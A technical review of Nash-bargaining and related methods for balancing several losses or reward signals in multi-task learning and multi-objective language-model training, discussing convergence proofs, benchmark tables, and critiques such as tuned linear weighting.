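Maximizing the product of gains at every step does not necessarily maximize the product of the final gains. Suppose a network has two parameters, which we can treat as a position on a map. Task 1's loss is the distance from that position to point A, and task 2's loss is the distance to point B, which is 10 units from A. Training starts 10 units from A and 6 units from B.

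Both gradients have length 1, so each small step bisects the angle between the directions to A and B and reduces both distances equally. Training stops on the line between the two points, 7 units from A and 3 from B. Each task has gained 3, and the product of these gains, 9, is the highest possible.

Now suppose task 1's loss is the fourth power of the distance to A. Its gradient is longer but has the same direction, so Nash-MTL follows the same path and stops at the same place. But the product of the final gains is now about 5% higher at a point 7.66 units from A than where Nash-MTL stops. With two tasks, the path depends only on the directions of the gradients, so the method can't maximize that product for both versions of the loss.

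The result also depends on where training starts. If it starts on the line, 1 unit from A and 9 from B, no step helps both tasks, so the parameters never move. Relative to a fallback where both original losses are 10, the gains at this point are 9 and 1, with a product of 9, while the midpoint would give gains of 5 and 5, with a product of 25. The disagreement point moves with the parameters, so small enough steps never undo a task's earlier gains, however large its advantage.

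### What the convergence theorems prove

Navon and colleagues prove that Nash-MTL approaches a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the tasks' gradients is zero. They make the following assumptions:

- The losses are bounded below, and no loss can stay below a fixed level arbitrarily far from the starting point.
- The gradients change at a limited rate, with an upper bound $L$.
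- The gradients are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) everywhere training goes, except at Pareto stationary points.
- The trainer multiplies each step by the smallest value of $1/(LK\alpha_i)$ across the tasks.

Every task's loss then falls at every step, and some subsequence of the parameters converges to a Pareto stationary point, though the theorem doesn't determine which one.

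Navon and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they claim that the parameters converge to a Pareto optimal point if the losses are also convex. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) describes the limit as only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other point is better for every task at once.

The difference can be large. Suppose that task 1's loss is $x^2/2$, task 2's is $y^2/2$, and training starts at $x = 1$ and $y = 10$. (To satisfy the first assumption, one can add penalties that begin outside this region.) With the step size in the theorem, the first step reduces both $x$ and $y$ by 0.5, the next by 0.25, and so on. Training converges to $x = 0$ and $y = 9$. Task 2's loss is still 40.5, although it could fall to zero without raising task 1's loss. But task 1 can't improve further, so no step improves both tasks.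 Ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the losses would bring both losses to zero.

The experiments used ordinary learning-rate schedules instead of the theorem's step size, and they used small batches of data, so the proof doesn't directly cover them. In the example, steps of a fixed length would make $x$ jump back and forth around zero while $y$ kept falling.

### The experiments of 2022

Navon and colleagues compared Nash-MTL with about ten other methods on three supervised-learning benchmarks: predicting 11 properties of molecules (QM9), three tasks on indoor scenes (NYUv2) and two tasks on street scenes (Cityscapes). The table shows how much worse, in per cent, the tasks did on average than when each had its own network, averaged over three random seeds. Negative numbers mean the shared network did better.

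| Benchmark | Nash-MTL | Best other method | Sum of log losses | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 177.6 |
| NYUv2 | −4.0 | −0.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Cityscapes | 6.8 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 22.6 |

Comparing Nash-MTL with the sum of log losses shows how much of its improvement over the plain sum comes from being unaffected by the scale of each loss. Both methods have this property, but the sum of log losses needs only one backward pass and doesn't adjust for conflicts between gradients. It achieves 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement on QM9 but only about an eighth on NYUv2.

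Minimizing the sum of log losses weights each task's gradient by the reciprocal of its current loss, so the tasks with the smallest losses get the largest weights. Despite the logarithms, this sum is not Nash welfare. On QM9, this method had lower errors than separate networks on some energies, but its error on the molecules' dipole moment was more than four times as high as theirs. Nash-MTL's errors were more balanced.

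In the robot test, one policy learned ten tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window. Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, about the same as ten separate policies (90%). The best competing shared policy reached 84%, and simply training one policy on all the tasks reached 49%. Each figure averages the best evaluations from ten runs with different seeds, which inflates every method's score.

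In 2022 these were the best results on most of the benchmarks. However, the plain sum weighted every task equally, and Navon and colleagues did not search for better fixed weights. Researchers have since applied the method to language models with several reward signals. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation to merge specialized parts of a network.

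### Learning the bargaining powers

AuxiNash, the method of Shamsian and colleagues for a main task with helper tasks, changes the equation for the weights to

$$\alpha_i\,(g_i \cdot d) = p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is task $i$'s bargaining power. Powers have less effect than one might expect. If two gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, the weights are $\sqrt{p_i}$. Powers of 0.9 and 0.1 then make the step favour the first task by three to one, not nine to one.

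The trainer doesn't have to choose the powers in advance. AuxiNash adjusts them during training to reduce the main task's loss on data the network hasn't trained on. It estimates how a small change in the powers would alter the weights, how the new weights would alter the trained parameters, and how those parameters would affect the loss. The first effect has an exact formula. Calculating the second exactly requires too much computation in a large network, so AuxiNash approximates it.

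In a small demonstration with one helpful and one harmful auxiliary task, the method learned to use the helpful task and ignore the harmful one. Shamsian and colleagues also prove that the method converges to a Pareto stationary point when the bargaining powers change during training, again assuming linearly independent gradients.

AuxiNash uses bargaining to improve a main task rather than to share gains among people. The helper tasks matter only for that purpose, and AuxiNash can give almost no bargaining power to one that doesn't help. If the parties were groups of users, someone would have to decide whose validation loss the bargaining powers should minimize, even though a fair rule was supposed to settle that question.

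### A common analysis and a more stable version

Hu and colleagues show that convergence doesn't depend on anything specific to bargaining. They require every step to be a weighted average of the tasks' gradients and not to make any task worse to first order.

Write the step as $d = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, and let $F$ be the sum of the losses, assumed to be non-negative. Because every $g_i \cdot d$ is at least zero and no $\lambda_i$ exceeds one,

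$$\sum_i g_i \cdot d \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,(g_i \cdot d) = \|d\|^2.$$

The left side is the rate at which $F$ falls. If $L$ now bounds how quickly the gradient of $F$ changes, a step of $d/L$ reduces $F$ by at least $\|d\|^2/(2L)$. Since $F$ can't fall below zero, the sum of $\|d\|^2$ over all steps is at most $2LF_0$, where $F_0$ is the starting value. At least one of the first $T$ steps therefore has $\|d\| \le \sqrt{2LF_0/T}$.

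The shortest weighted average of the gradients is at most that long, and its length measures how far the parameters are from Pareto stationarity. This gives a convergence rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ without assuming linearly independent gradients. Plain gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum converges at the same rate, so the rate is no reason to prefer Nash-MTL.

The original Nash-MTL satisfies the second property but not the first, because its weights needn't sum to one. Its step has a fixed length even where the tasks can barely be improved together, so it can overshoot. Hu and colleagues divide the weights by their sum and call the result Nash-MTL*. For two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.99, this shortens the step from 1.41 to 0.07.

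Hu and colleagues compared the two versions on a network that predicts whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year. The objectives were accurate predictions and two measures of equal treatment between groups. The original version was so unstable that they left it out of their results table, while Nash-MTL* converged smoothly. But another method, which takes the average gradient and moves it to the nearest direction that doesn't hurt any task, did better on all three objectives. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 76.2% for Nash-MTL*. Hu and colleagues say the experiments are meant to check the theory, not to rank the methods.

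The shorter steps can stop training before every task reaches its minimum. In the earlier example with losses $x^2/2$ and $y^2/2$, Nash-MTL* also stops at $x = 0$ and $y = 9$. As task 1 approaches its minimum, its gradient shrinks and its weight approaches one, so the step for both tasks shrinks to zero.

Requiring that no step hurts any party also gives every party a veto, including a malicious one. Hu and colleagues tested this with ten clients who jointly trained an image classifier. In each round, an attacker contributed a gradient nearly opposite to one client's. Nash-MTL* reached 43.3% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for the two best methods and 54.1% for a baseline without an attacker. One of those two methods limits the weight of any single gradient, and its steps may make some parties worse off.

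The analysis and experiments all use gradients computed on the full dataset. Training on small batches, which is standard for large networks, adds noise that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Is tuned linear weighting just as good?

The main objection to Nash-MTL and similar methods is that a fixed weighted sum of the losses may do equally well. In a convex problem, no way of combining gradients can beat a well-chosen weighted sum on every task. This result does not cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, so the methods have to be compared by experiment.

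Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and one other language (*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, 2022). They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as changing the weights of the losses, and plotted the curve of best trade-offs between the two languages. Five specialized methods with tuned learning rates produced results on this curve but not beyond it. In most runs, the weights these methods set barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weighting.

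With Romanian, which had far less training data than French, one fixed mixture gave the best test results for both languages. The specialized methods chose nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They added the losses with equal weights and used standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No specialized method consistently did better on their image and robot benchmarks. They suggest specialized methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. Xin and colleagues instead argue that the specialized methods usually reach a different trade-off than equal weights do, and that earlier studies didn't tune their baselines enough.

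Neither comparison included Nash-MTL, but the five methods that Xin and colleagues tested included a similar one, IMTL, which looks for a step with the same cosine to every task's gradient. With two tasks, IMTL and Nash-MTL choose the same direction if both use gradients of the same parameters. All the translation experiments had two tasks, so they give some reason to doubt that Nash-MTL would beat tuned weights in that setting. They provide little evidence about problems with 11 tasks, where the two methods can choose different directions.

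Experiments by Xin and colleagues also raise a doubt about the 2022 Nash-MTL results. They found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Navon and colleagues tried three learning rates on QM9 and used one fixed schedule for the image benchmarks. The small differences between seeds therefore don't show that the methods would rank the same with better tuning. However, the difference on QM9 between 62.0 and 177.6 is large, and neither critical paper shows that tuned weights or protections against overfitting would eliminate it.

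Defenders of gradient methods can reply that tuning fixed weights also takes a lot of compute. Shamsian and colleagues point out that the number of combinations in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With 11 tasks there are ten ratios to choose, and trying five values for each would require almost 10 million training runs. A method that finds a reasonable compromise in one run is valuable even if some fixed weighting could match it. However, there are more efficient searches than a grid, and the sum of log losses came close to Nash-MTL on QM9 without any search over weights.

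The extra backward passes also use computing power that the trainer could use for something else. In the translation experiments, computing a separate gradient for each language reduced training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With fixed weights, Xin and colleagues could train a network four times as deep at about the same speed, and this improved translation for both languages. Nash-MTL can avoid most of this extra computation by recomputing its weights only occasionally, but it is then even closer to linear weighting.

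Another reply is that tuning requires a standard for what counts as a good compromise. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of the specialized methods changed with the importance they gave each language. If the parties are people, the weights are what they disagree about. A developer could settle the disagreement by training with several fixed weightings and choosing the run with the highest product of final gains over a stated fallback. Unlike Nash-MTL, this directly targets the product of final gains, but it can only find the best of the runs the developer has tried.

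## Training language models on several reward signals

Developers often train a language model on several scores at once, such as whether an answer is correct, how long it is and how clearly it sets out its steps. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of responses, gives each response a score $s_k$ and computes its advantage

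$$A_k = \frac{s_k - \bar{s}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With several objectives, Nash's product can enter in three places: the scores of each response, the weights on the objectives' advantages, or the combination of their gradients.

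### Multiplying the scores of each response

The simplest change is to multiply a response's scores instead of adding them.

```
for each prompt:
    sample K responses; let r[i][k] be response k's score on objective i
    s[k] = product over i of (r[i][k] - d[i])
    A[k] = (s[k] - mean(s)) / std(s)
update the policy with the advantages A
```

Suppose that four responses have the scores below on two objectives and that both disagreement values are zero.

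| Response | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0 | −0.58 | 0.09 | −0.98 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0 | −0.58 | 0.09 | −0.98 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.73 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

Training on the sum makes the first three responses less likely to the same degree. Training on the product makes the balanced response (0.5, 0.5) more likely and the two lopsided ones less likely. This method multiplies the rewards before averaging, so it optimizes expected welfare.

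Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the combined score. If the last response scored (0.501, 0.5), the sums would differ by only 0.001, but the advantages would still be −0.58 and 1.73. A tiny difference, which may be noise in the scoring, then has the same effect as a large one. Prompts whose responses score nearly the same also get as much influence as prompts whose responses differ widely, so the trainer no longer maximizes exactly the average product.

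Even after normalization, the sum depends on each objective's units. If the second objective's scores were ten times as large, the advantages under the sum would be −1.42, −0.01, 1.40 and 0.03, and training would favour (0.1, 0.9). The advantages under the product would stay the same. Using the geometric mean instead of the product changes them only slightly, to −0.99, 0.78, −0.99 and 1.20.

### Weighting the advantages

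To maximize the product of the average scores instead, the trainer can use the weights $1/(J_i - d_i)$, estimating each $J_i$ over the whole batch.

```
for each batch:
    J[i] = mean of r[i][k] over all responses in the batch
    w[i] = 1 / (J[i] - d[i])
    for each prompt:
        A[k] = sum over i of w[i] * (r[i][k] - group mean of r[i])
    update the policy with the advantages A
```

Here, the best response depends on how well the model does on other prompts. If the batch averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 1.25 and 5, and the response with rewards (0.1, 0.9) gets the highest advantage of the four. The first method would make this response less likely regardless of the averages.

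The pseudocode doesn't divide each objective's advantages by their own standard deviation, because that would make the objective's influence on training depend on the units of its scores again. If the scores grew tenfold, the standardized advantages would stay the same, but the objective's weight would fall to a tenth.

### Combining the gradients

The third option is to use the Nash-MTL equation on a separate policy gradient for each objective, which requires a backward pass for each.

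```
for each batch:
    for each objective i:
        A[i][k] = r[i][k] - group mean of r[i]
        g[i] = policy gradient computed with A[i]
    find alpha[i] > 0 such that
        alpha[i] * (g[i] · sum over j of alpha[j] * g[j]) = 1
    move the parameters along the sum over i of alpha[i] * g[i]
```

Suppose the four responses are equally likely and the policy has a separate parameter for each. Each objective's gradient is then proportional to its scores minus their average, which gives (0.375, −0.025, −0.425, 0.075) and (−0.4, 0, 0.4, 0). The cosine of the angle between the gradients is −0.99. With two objectives, Nash-MTL adds the normalized gradients, so most of the push towards the lopsided responses cancels. The next table shows the resulting advantages, with each column rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

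| Response | Weights for averages (0.525, 0.5) | Weights for averages (0.8, 0.2) | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | −0.99 | −1.44 | −0.68 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.58 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | −0.11 | 1.38 | −0.47 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1.65 | 0.09 | 1.73 |

Of these methods, only multiplying each response's scores makes a response that scores (0.5, 0.5) more likely. The others use the average of each score, and an even mix of responses scoring (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has the same averages as (0.5, 0.5).

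GDPO, a 2026 method, comes close to Nash-MTL without separate backward passes. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), GDPO normalizes each reward's advantages separately and then adds them. For these four responses, it gives the same advantages as Nash-MTL up to scale. In a real network, the two methods can differ because responses share parameters.

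### Transforming rewards before adding them

Learned rewards can be negative, which rules out multiplying them directly. A log-sigmoid transformation proposed in 2024 avoids this by replacing each reward $r_i$ with

$$\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the fraction is the probability that a person prefers the new response to the reference. Adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. Subtracting the reference also cancels the unknown constant in each learned reward.

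Suppose one response exceeds the reference by 4 on one objective and falls short by 2 on the other, while a second response exceeds it by 1 on both. Both plain sums are 2, but the products of the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.53, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response. But unlike Nash welfare, this score depends on the units of the rewards. Gains of (3, −0.5) rank below (1, 1), but dividing the second objective's rewards by ten reverses the order.

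### How often objectives interfere

Lu and Jiang tested what happens when a language model trains on several rewards. They compared nine existing methods. Five work with rewards:

- linear weighting, with equal weights
- dynamic weighting, which changes the weights during training
- a Lagrangian method, which enforces minimum scores
- smooth Tchebycheff, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its target
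- PAMA, which looks for a combination of rewards that minimizes a norm

The other four methods, MGDA, GradNorm, FAMO and Nash-MTL, work with gradients. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, GradNorm balances their sizes, and FAMO balances how fast the losses fall. None of the nine methods multiplies each response's scores together or weights advantages by $1/(J_i - d_i)$.

The study covers nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets, two in mathematics and one each in instruction following, programming, safety and summarization. But it doesn't test every combination. The full comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, uses three small models, and the larger models mostly ran with one method each.

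Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference if its score falls from its peak by more than both the normal noise between evaluations and 15% of its observed range, and another objective improves after that peak. They chose 15% because it separated their accuracy-only runs, where scores fell by at most 11% of the range, from their joint training runs, where they fell by 23% to 45%.

On MATH-500, they ran the nine methods and one of their own on three models, using REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method without clipping. Accuracy suffered interference in 19 of the 30 runs: 18 of the 20 on two Qwen2.5 models and one of the ten on Qwen3-1.7B. Under GRPO, which limits how far each update can change the probabilities, the pattern was similar. (The text counts 21 affected runs, but the breakdown by model adds up to 20.)

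To check that the cause was joint training, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone. The table gives final averages over three seeds.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
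| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

When training used all three objectives, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and then fell by 0.141, compared with a peak of 0.59 and a fall of 0.059 when accuracy was the only objective. So the other two objectives account for most of the decline, though accuracy still ended far above where it started.

The conciseness reward probably explains much of this. A response earns it by being shorter than the running average of all training responses so far. That average falls as responses get shorter, so later responses must be even shorter to earn the reward. The same reward shortened programs from 73 tokens to 19, while the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content.

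This pressure affected some models less than others. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while its responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Other models of similar size shortened their responses to about 100 tokens, and most of them became less accurate. Ministral-8B's accuracy on algebra problems, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.51. No interference appeared on GSM8K, the easier mathematics dataset, where equal weights raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 0.08 to 0.85.

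Joint training has lower accuracy than training on accuracy alone but higher Nash welfare, with a product of the three final averages of 0.345 compared with 0.285. If accuracy is the main goal and the other two rewards are minor preferences, Nash welfare with equal powers is the wrong objective.

Multiplying each response's three rewards would have a different effect. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the product is 1 only if the response is correct, clear and short, so a wrong answer would get no reward for being short. But only 2% of answers are correct at the start of training, so at least 85% of groups of eight responses would contain only zeros and provide no training signal.

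### How Nash-MTL did

Nash-MTL did not prevent interference on the Qwen2.5 models. On the untuned 1.5B model, accuracy under Nash-MTL fell at least 0.10 from its peak and ended no higher than 0.42. On the instruction-tuned version, under every method except PAMA, accuracy peaked between 0.53 and 0.58 and then fell by 0.10 to 0.16, dropping below its starting value of 0.48. On Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, but so did most other methods.

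The gradients make this less surprising. Lu and Jiang found that the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative and approached zero. When the gradients are at right angles, Nash-MTL has no conflict to resolve, although accuracy still declines over many updates.

The results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, allow a more exact comparison. Here "helpfulness" is a word count capped at 150. The last column is the product of the three averages.

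| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.519 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 | 0.480 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 | 0.478 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 | 0.463 |
| Dynamic weighting | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.456 |
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.448 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.407 |
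| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.323 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fixed weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.582 |

Nash-MTL comes seventh of the ten methods, and a fixed weighting beats them all. This supports the earlier point that dividing each step fairly doesn't maximize the product of the final results. However, the standard deviation of Nash-MTL's helpfulness across seeds was 0.307, so its average is very uncertain. Each method's conciseness score is also relative to its own earlier responses, so that column is a poor basis for comparing methods. The starting model can't serve as the disagreement point here, because conciseness starts at its maximum of 1 and no policy can improve on it.

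### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference by asking how a small update changes each objective. Suppose that the trainer maximizes a combined score $s$ while penalizing changes to the policy. The best new policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $\eta$ is the step size. For small $\eta$, a response's probability changes by a factor of about $1 + \eta(s - \bar{s})$. The average of objective $m$ therefore changes by approximately

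$$\eta \,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where the covariance is over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective. For a weighted sum, the covariance is $\sum_j \lambda_j \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$, so an objective can decline if it has a negative covariance with others that carry more weight or vary more.

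The law applies to any way of scoring responses, including the product. In the group of four responses, the second objective has zero covariance with both the sum and the product, so training on either would leave that objective's average unchanged to first order. Training on the product does, however, shift probability from lopsided responses to balanced ones.

The simplest case has two responses, one good and one bad for objective $m$. If the bad response has the higher combined score $s$, each update multiplies its odds by $e^{\eta(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}})}$, and objective $m$ declines until only the bad response remains.

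For example, suppose one response is correct but long and unclear, with scores of (1, 0, 0) for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and the other is wrong but short and clear, with scores of (0, 1, 1). Their total scores are 1 and 2. If the model starts by giving the wrong response 10% of the time and $\eta = 1$, the odds of the wrong response grow 2.7-fold at each step. After five steps, accuracy has fallen from 0.9 to 0.06.

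If the trainer multiplies the scores of each response, both products are zero, so training doesn't change the model. If it maximizes the product of the average scores, $(1-p)p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the wrong response, training stops at $p = 2/3$. This keeps the model from always giving the wrong response, but accuracy still falls to one third because two of the three objectives favour that response.

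In the experiments, the law explained some declines but not others. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of training prompts and fell slightly, but on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though it had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts. The average covariance was also positive for the programs and summaries that got worse.

Lu and Jiang attribute these exceptions to the law covering only one update. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the covariance stays positive, the law predicts an improvement at every update. Another possible reason is that the law assumes an update can change each response's probability independently. But in a network, learning to shorten the answer to one problem can also shorten the answers to harder problems that need more steps.

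They also offer a theorem to explain why models differ. Under the theorem, training converges well if a constant that depends on the model is positive. But they assume that no token ever has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, which limits the probability of the best response of $L$ tokens to $(1-\epsilon)^L$. The positive term in the constant is then never more than about half the negative term, so the constant is always negative and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for any model.

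### COVER

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang propose, raises an objective's weight when its covariance is too low. After each batch, it computes the covariance between the objective's reward and the advantages used in the update, and adds it to a running average $\bar{c}_m$. It then increases the logarithm of the weight in proportion to the shortfall from a target $c_m^*$:

$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m).$$

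COVER is an alternative to Nash welfare that raises the weight of objectives that have stopped improving, even if they are already doing well, whereas Nash welfare gives high weight to objectives with low averages. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off near its maximum, and COVER kept raising its weight, from 33% to 44% of the total. The final accuracy was 0.830, only slightly below the 0.848 reached with equal weights. COVER also depends on the units of each reward, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its covariance by at least ten.

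The target for accuracy made a large difference on MATH-500. These are averages over three seeds for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The covariance of accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. It never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so at those settings COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every update, much like a schedule of increasing weights. Lu and Jiang did not test whether a large fixed weight would have done as well on MATH-500. On IFEval, a model trained with fixed weights equal to COVER's averages scored higher on helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729) but followed fewer instructions (0.676 against 0.714).

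For programs, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again while lowering conciseness. It didn't help with summaries, which lost almost half of their coverage within ten updates, before the weight had changed much. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but accuracy with equal weights varied so much between seeds that the size of the benefit is unclear. A target of 0.40, the best for the small model, gave the larger one an average accuracy of only 0.160 after 210 updates.

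### GTAlign

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, do multiply utilities. They treat a conversation as a game between the user and the language model, with utilities $U$ and $L$, and give each response the reward

$$W = \sqrt{UL}.$$

They subtract no disagreement values, so the disagreement point is zero for each utility. The trainer multiplies the utilities before averaging, as in the first of the three methods above, but it uses PPO, which estimates advantages with a learned value function instead of a group average.

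Both utilities are weighted sums of scores. The user's utility gives a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.2 to length and 0.3 to the delay caused by long reasoning. The model's utility, or "welfare", consists of the developers' goals for it, with a weight of 0.4 on answer quality, 0.2 on length and 0.4 on whether it reasons in the required format. In this format, the model writes out a table of payoffs for possible actions and chooses the action whose payoffs have the highest geometric mean.

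The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety, and compared the product with an equally weighted sum.

| Dataset | User: product | User: sum | Model: product | Model: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.417 | 0.292 | 0.611 | 0.626 |
| Writing | 0.465 | 0.397 | 0.753 | 0.780 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.656 | 0.618 | 0.816 | 0.798 |
| Safety | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.824 | 0.804 |

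Zhu and colleagues report that GTAlign's social welfare was on average 7.2% higher than that of the best alternative on each dataset. But this measure is the same geometric mean they trained on. More surprisingly, training on the product also gave a higher sum of utilities than training on the sum did, on all four datasets. This can't be explained by the two objectives balancing the user's and the model's utilities differently, since fully optimizing the sum should make it at least as high as training on the product does. The product may have been easier to optimize, or the training runs may have differed by chance.

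The two formulas also differ little here. With $U = 0.417$ and $L = 0.611$, the geometric mean is 0.505 and the average is 0.514. Both utilities depend heavily on answer quality and length, so the conflict between them is limited. At these values, the product gives a small gain in $U$ about 1.5 times the weight of an equal gain in $L$.

GTAlign also answered more mathematics questions correctly, 49.8% against 41.9% for the model trained on the sum. On safety prompts, its answer score was 0.980 against 0.609, but a separate analysis of behaviour on the same dataset found accuracies of 97% and 94%, so the answer scores probably exaggerate the difference. Human raters gave GTAlign an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained by imitation and 3.46 for the original model. They did not rate the model trained on the sum.

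### Two methods without a Nash product

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that training can get stuck if it never lets one objective decline temporarily. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, takes a weighted sum of the advantages but shrinks an objective's negative advantage when the others gain. If objective $k$ has a negative advantage and $S \ge 0$ is the weighted gain of the others, the method multiplies the negative advantage by

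$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{S/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. This factor is 1 when the others gain nothing and approaches zero as their gain rises. It doesn't depend on how much objective $k$ loses.

This method does nearly the opposite of Nash welfare. Using the four responses' differences from the group average as advantages, with equal weights and $\tau = 0.05$, gives combined advantages of 0.19, −0.01, 0.20 and 0.04. The method favours the two lopsided responses, which have the lowest products. With only two objectives, the "consensus" that overrides a loss on one is the other objective.

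Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be helpful and harmless. Another language model gave its responses an average score of 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, a method based on MGDA. None of the competing methods used a Nash product. The labels on the rows for single-objective training seem to be swapped, since the model labelled as trained for helpfulness scored low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness. Performance varied irregularly with the temperature $\tau$. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the sum of the two rewards was 2.68 at $\tau = 0.01$, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1.

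Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use no reward models in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method, RACO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each objective has its own pairs and its own loss. RACO has no reward scores to multiply, but one could still apply Nash-MTL to the gradients of the losses.

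RACO adds the objectives' gradients using weights chosen by the user, then corrects the result towards a direction that helps the objective that would otherwise improve least. The correction is another weighted mixture of the gradients, in which RACO caps each objective's weight at the one the user chose. For example, if the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, RACO reduces the 0.7 to 0.2. Without this cap, the correction could favour the objective the user cares about less.

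RACO achieved better trade-offs between quality and conciseness than both AMoPO and a plain weighted sum of DPO losses on 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was the less concise one. In safety tests on four models, a language-model judge that prioritized harmlessness compared RACO's responses with those of the same two methods. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO's win rate was between 53% and 77% in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, it was between 47% and 71%, and above 50% in five of the eight.

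Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it converges to a stationary point of the user's weighted sum. RACO therefore keeps that sum as its objective, though it may reach a better solution than ordinary training on the sum.

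## Training language models for several groups of people

The methods in the previous section start from scores that the developer already has. When the parties are groups of people, the developer must first use each group's comparisons of responses to learn what that group wants. Standard RLHF instead fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons.

### What pooling loses

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses and two groups of equal size.

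| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

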